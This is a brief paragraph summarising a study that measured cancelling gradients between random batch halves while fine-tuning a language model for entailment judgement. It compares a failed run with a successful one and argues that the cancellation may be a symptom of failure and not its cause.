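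Bui, Yao and Wang (2026), in *GRAIN*, measured cancelling gradients directly while fine-tuning a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They split each batch into two random halves and counted the steps at which the halves' gradients were small and pointed in opposing directions. This happened in 43.2% of steps in a run that ended with 52.7% accuracy, and in 12.4% of steps in a run that reached 84.5%. Random halves contain the same mix of examples on average, so this cancellation differs from the one between majority and minority groups. The halves' gradients will often oppose each other when the signal they share is weaker than the noise, so the cancellation could as easily be a symptom of the failed run as its cause.
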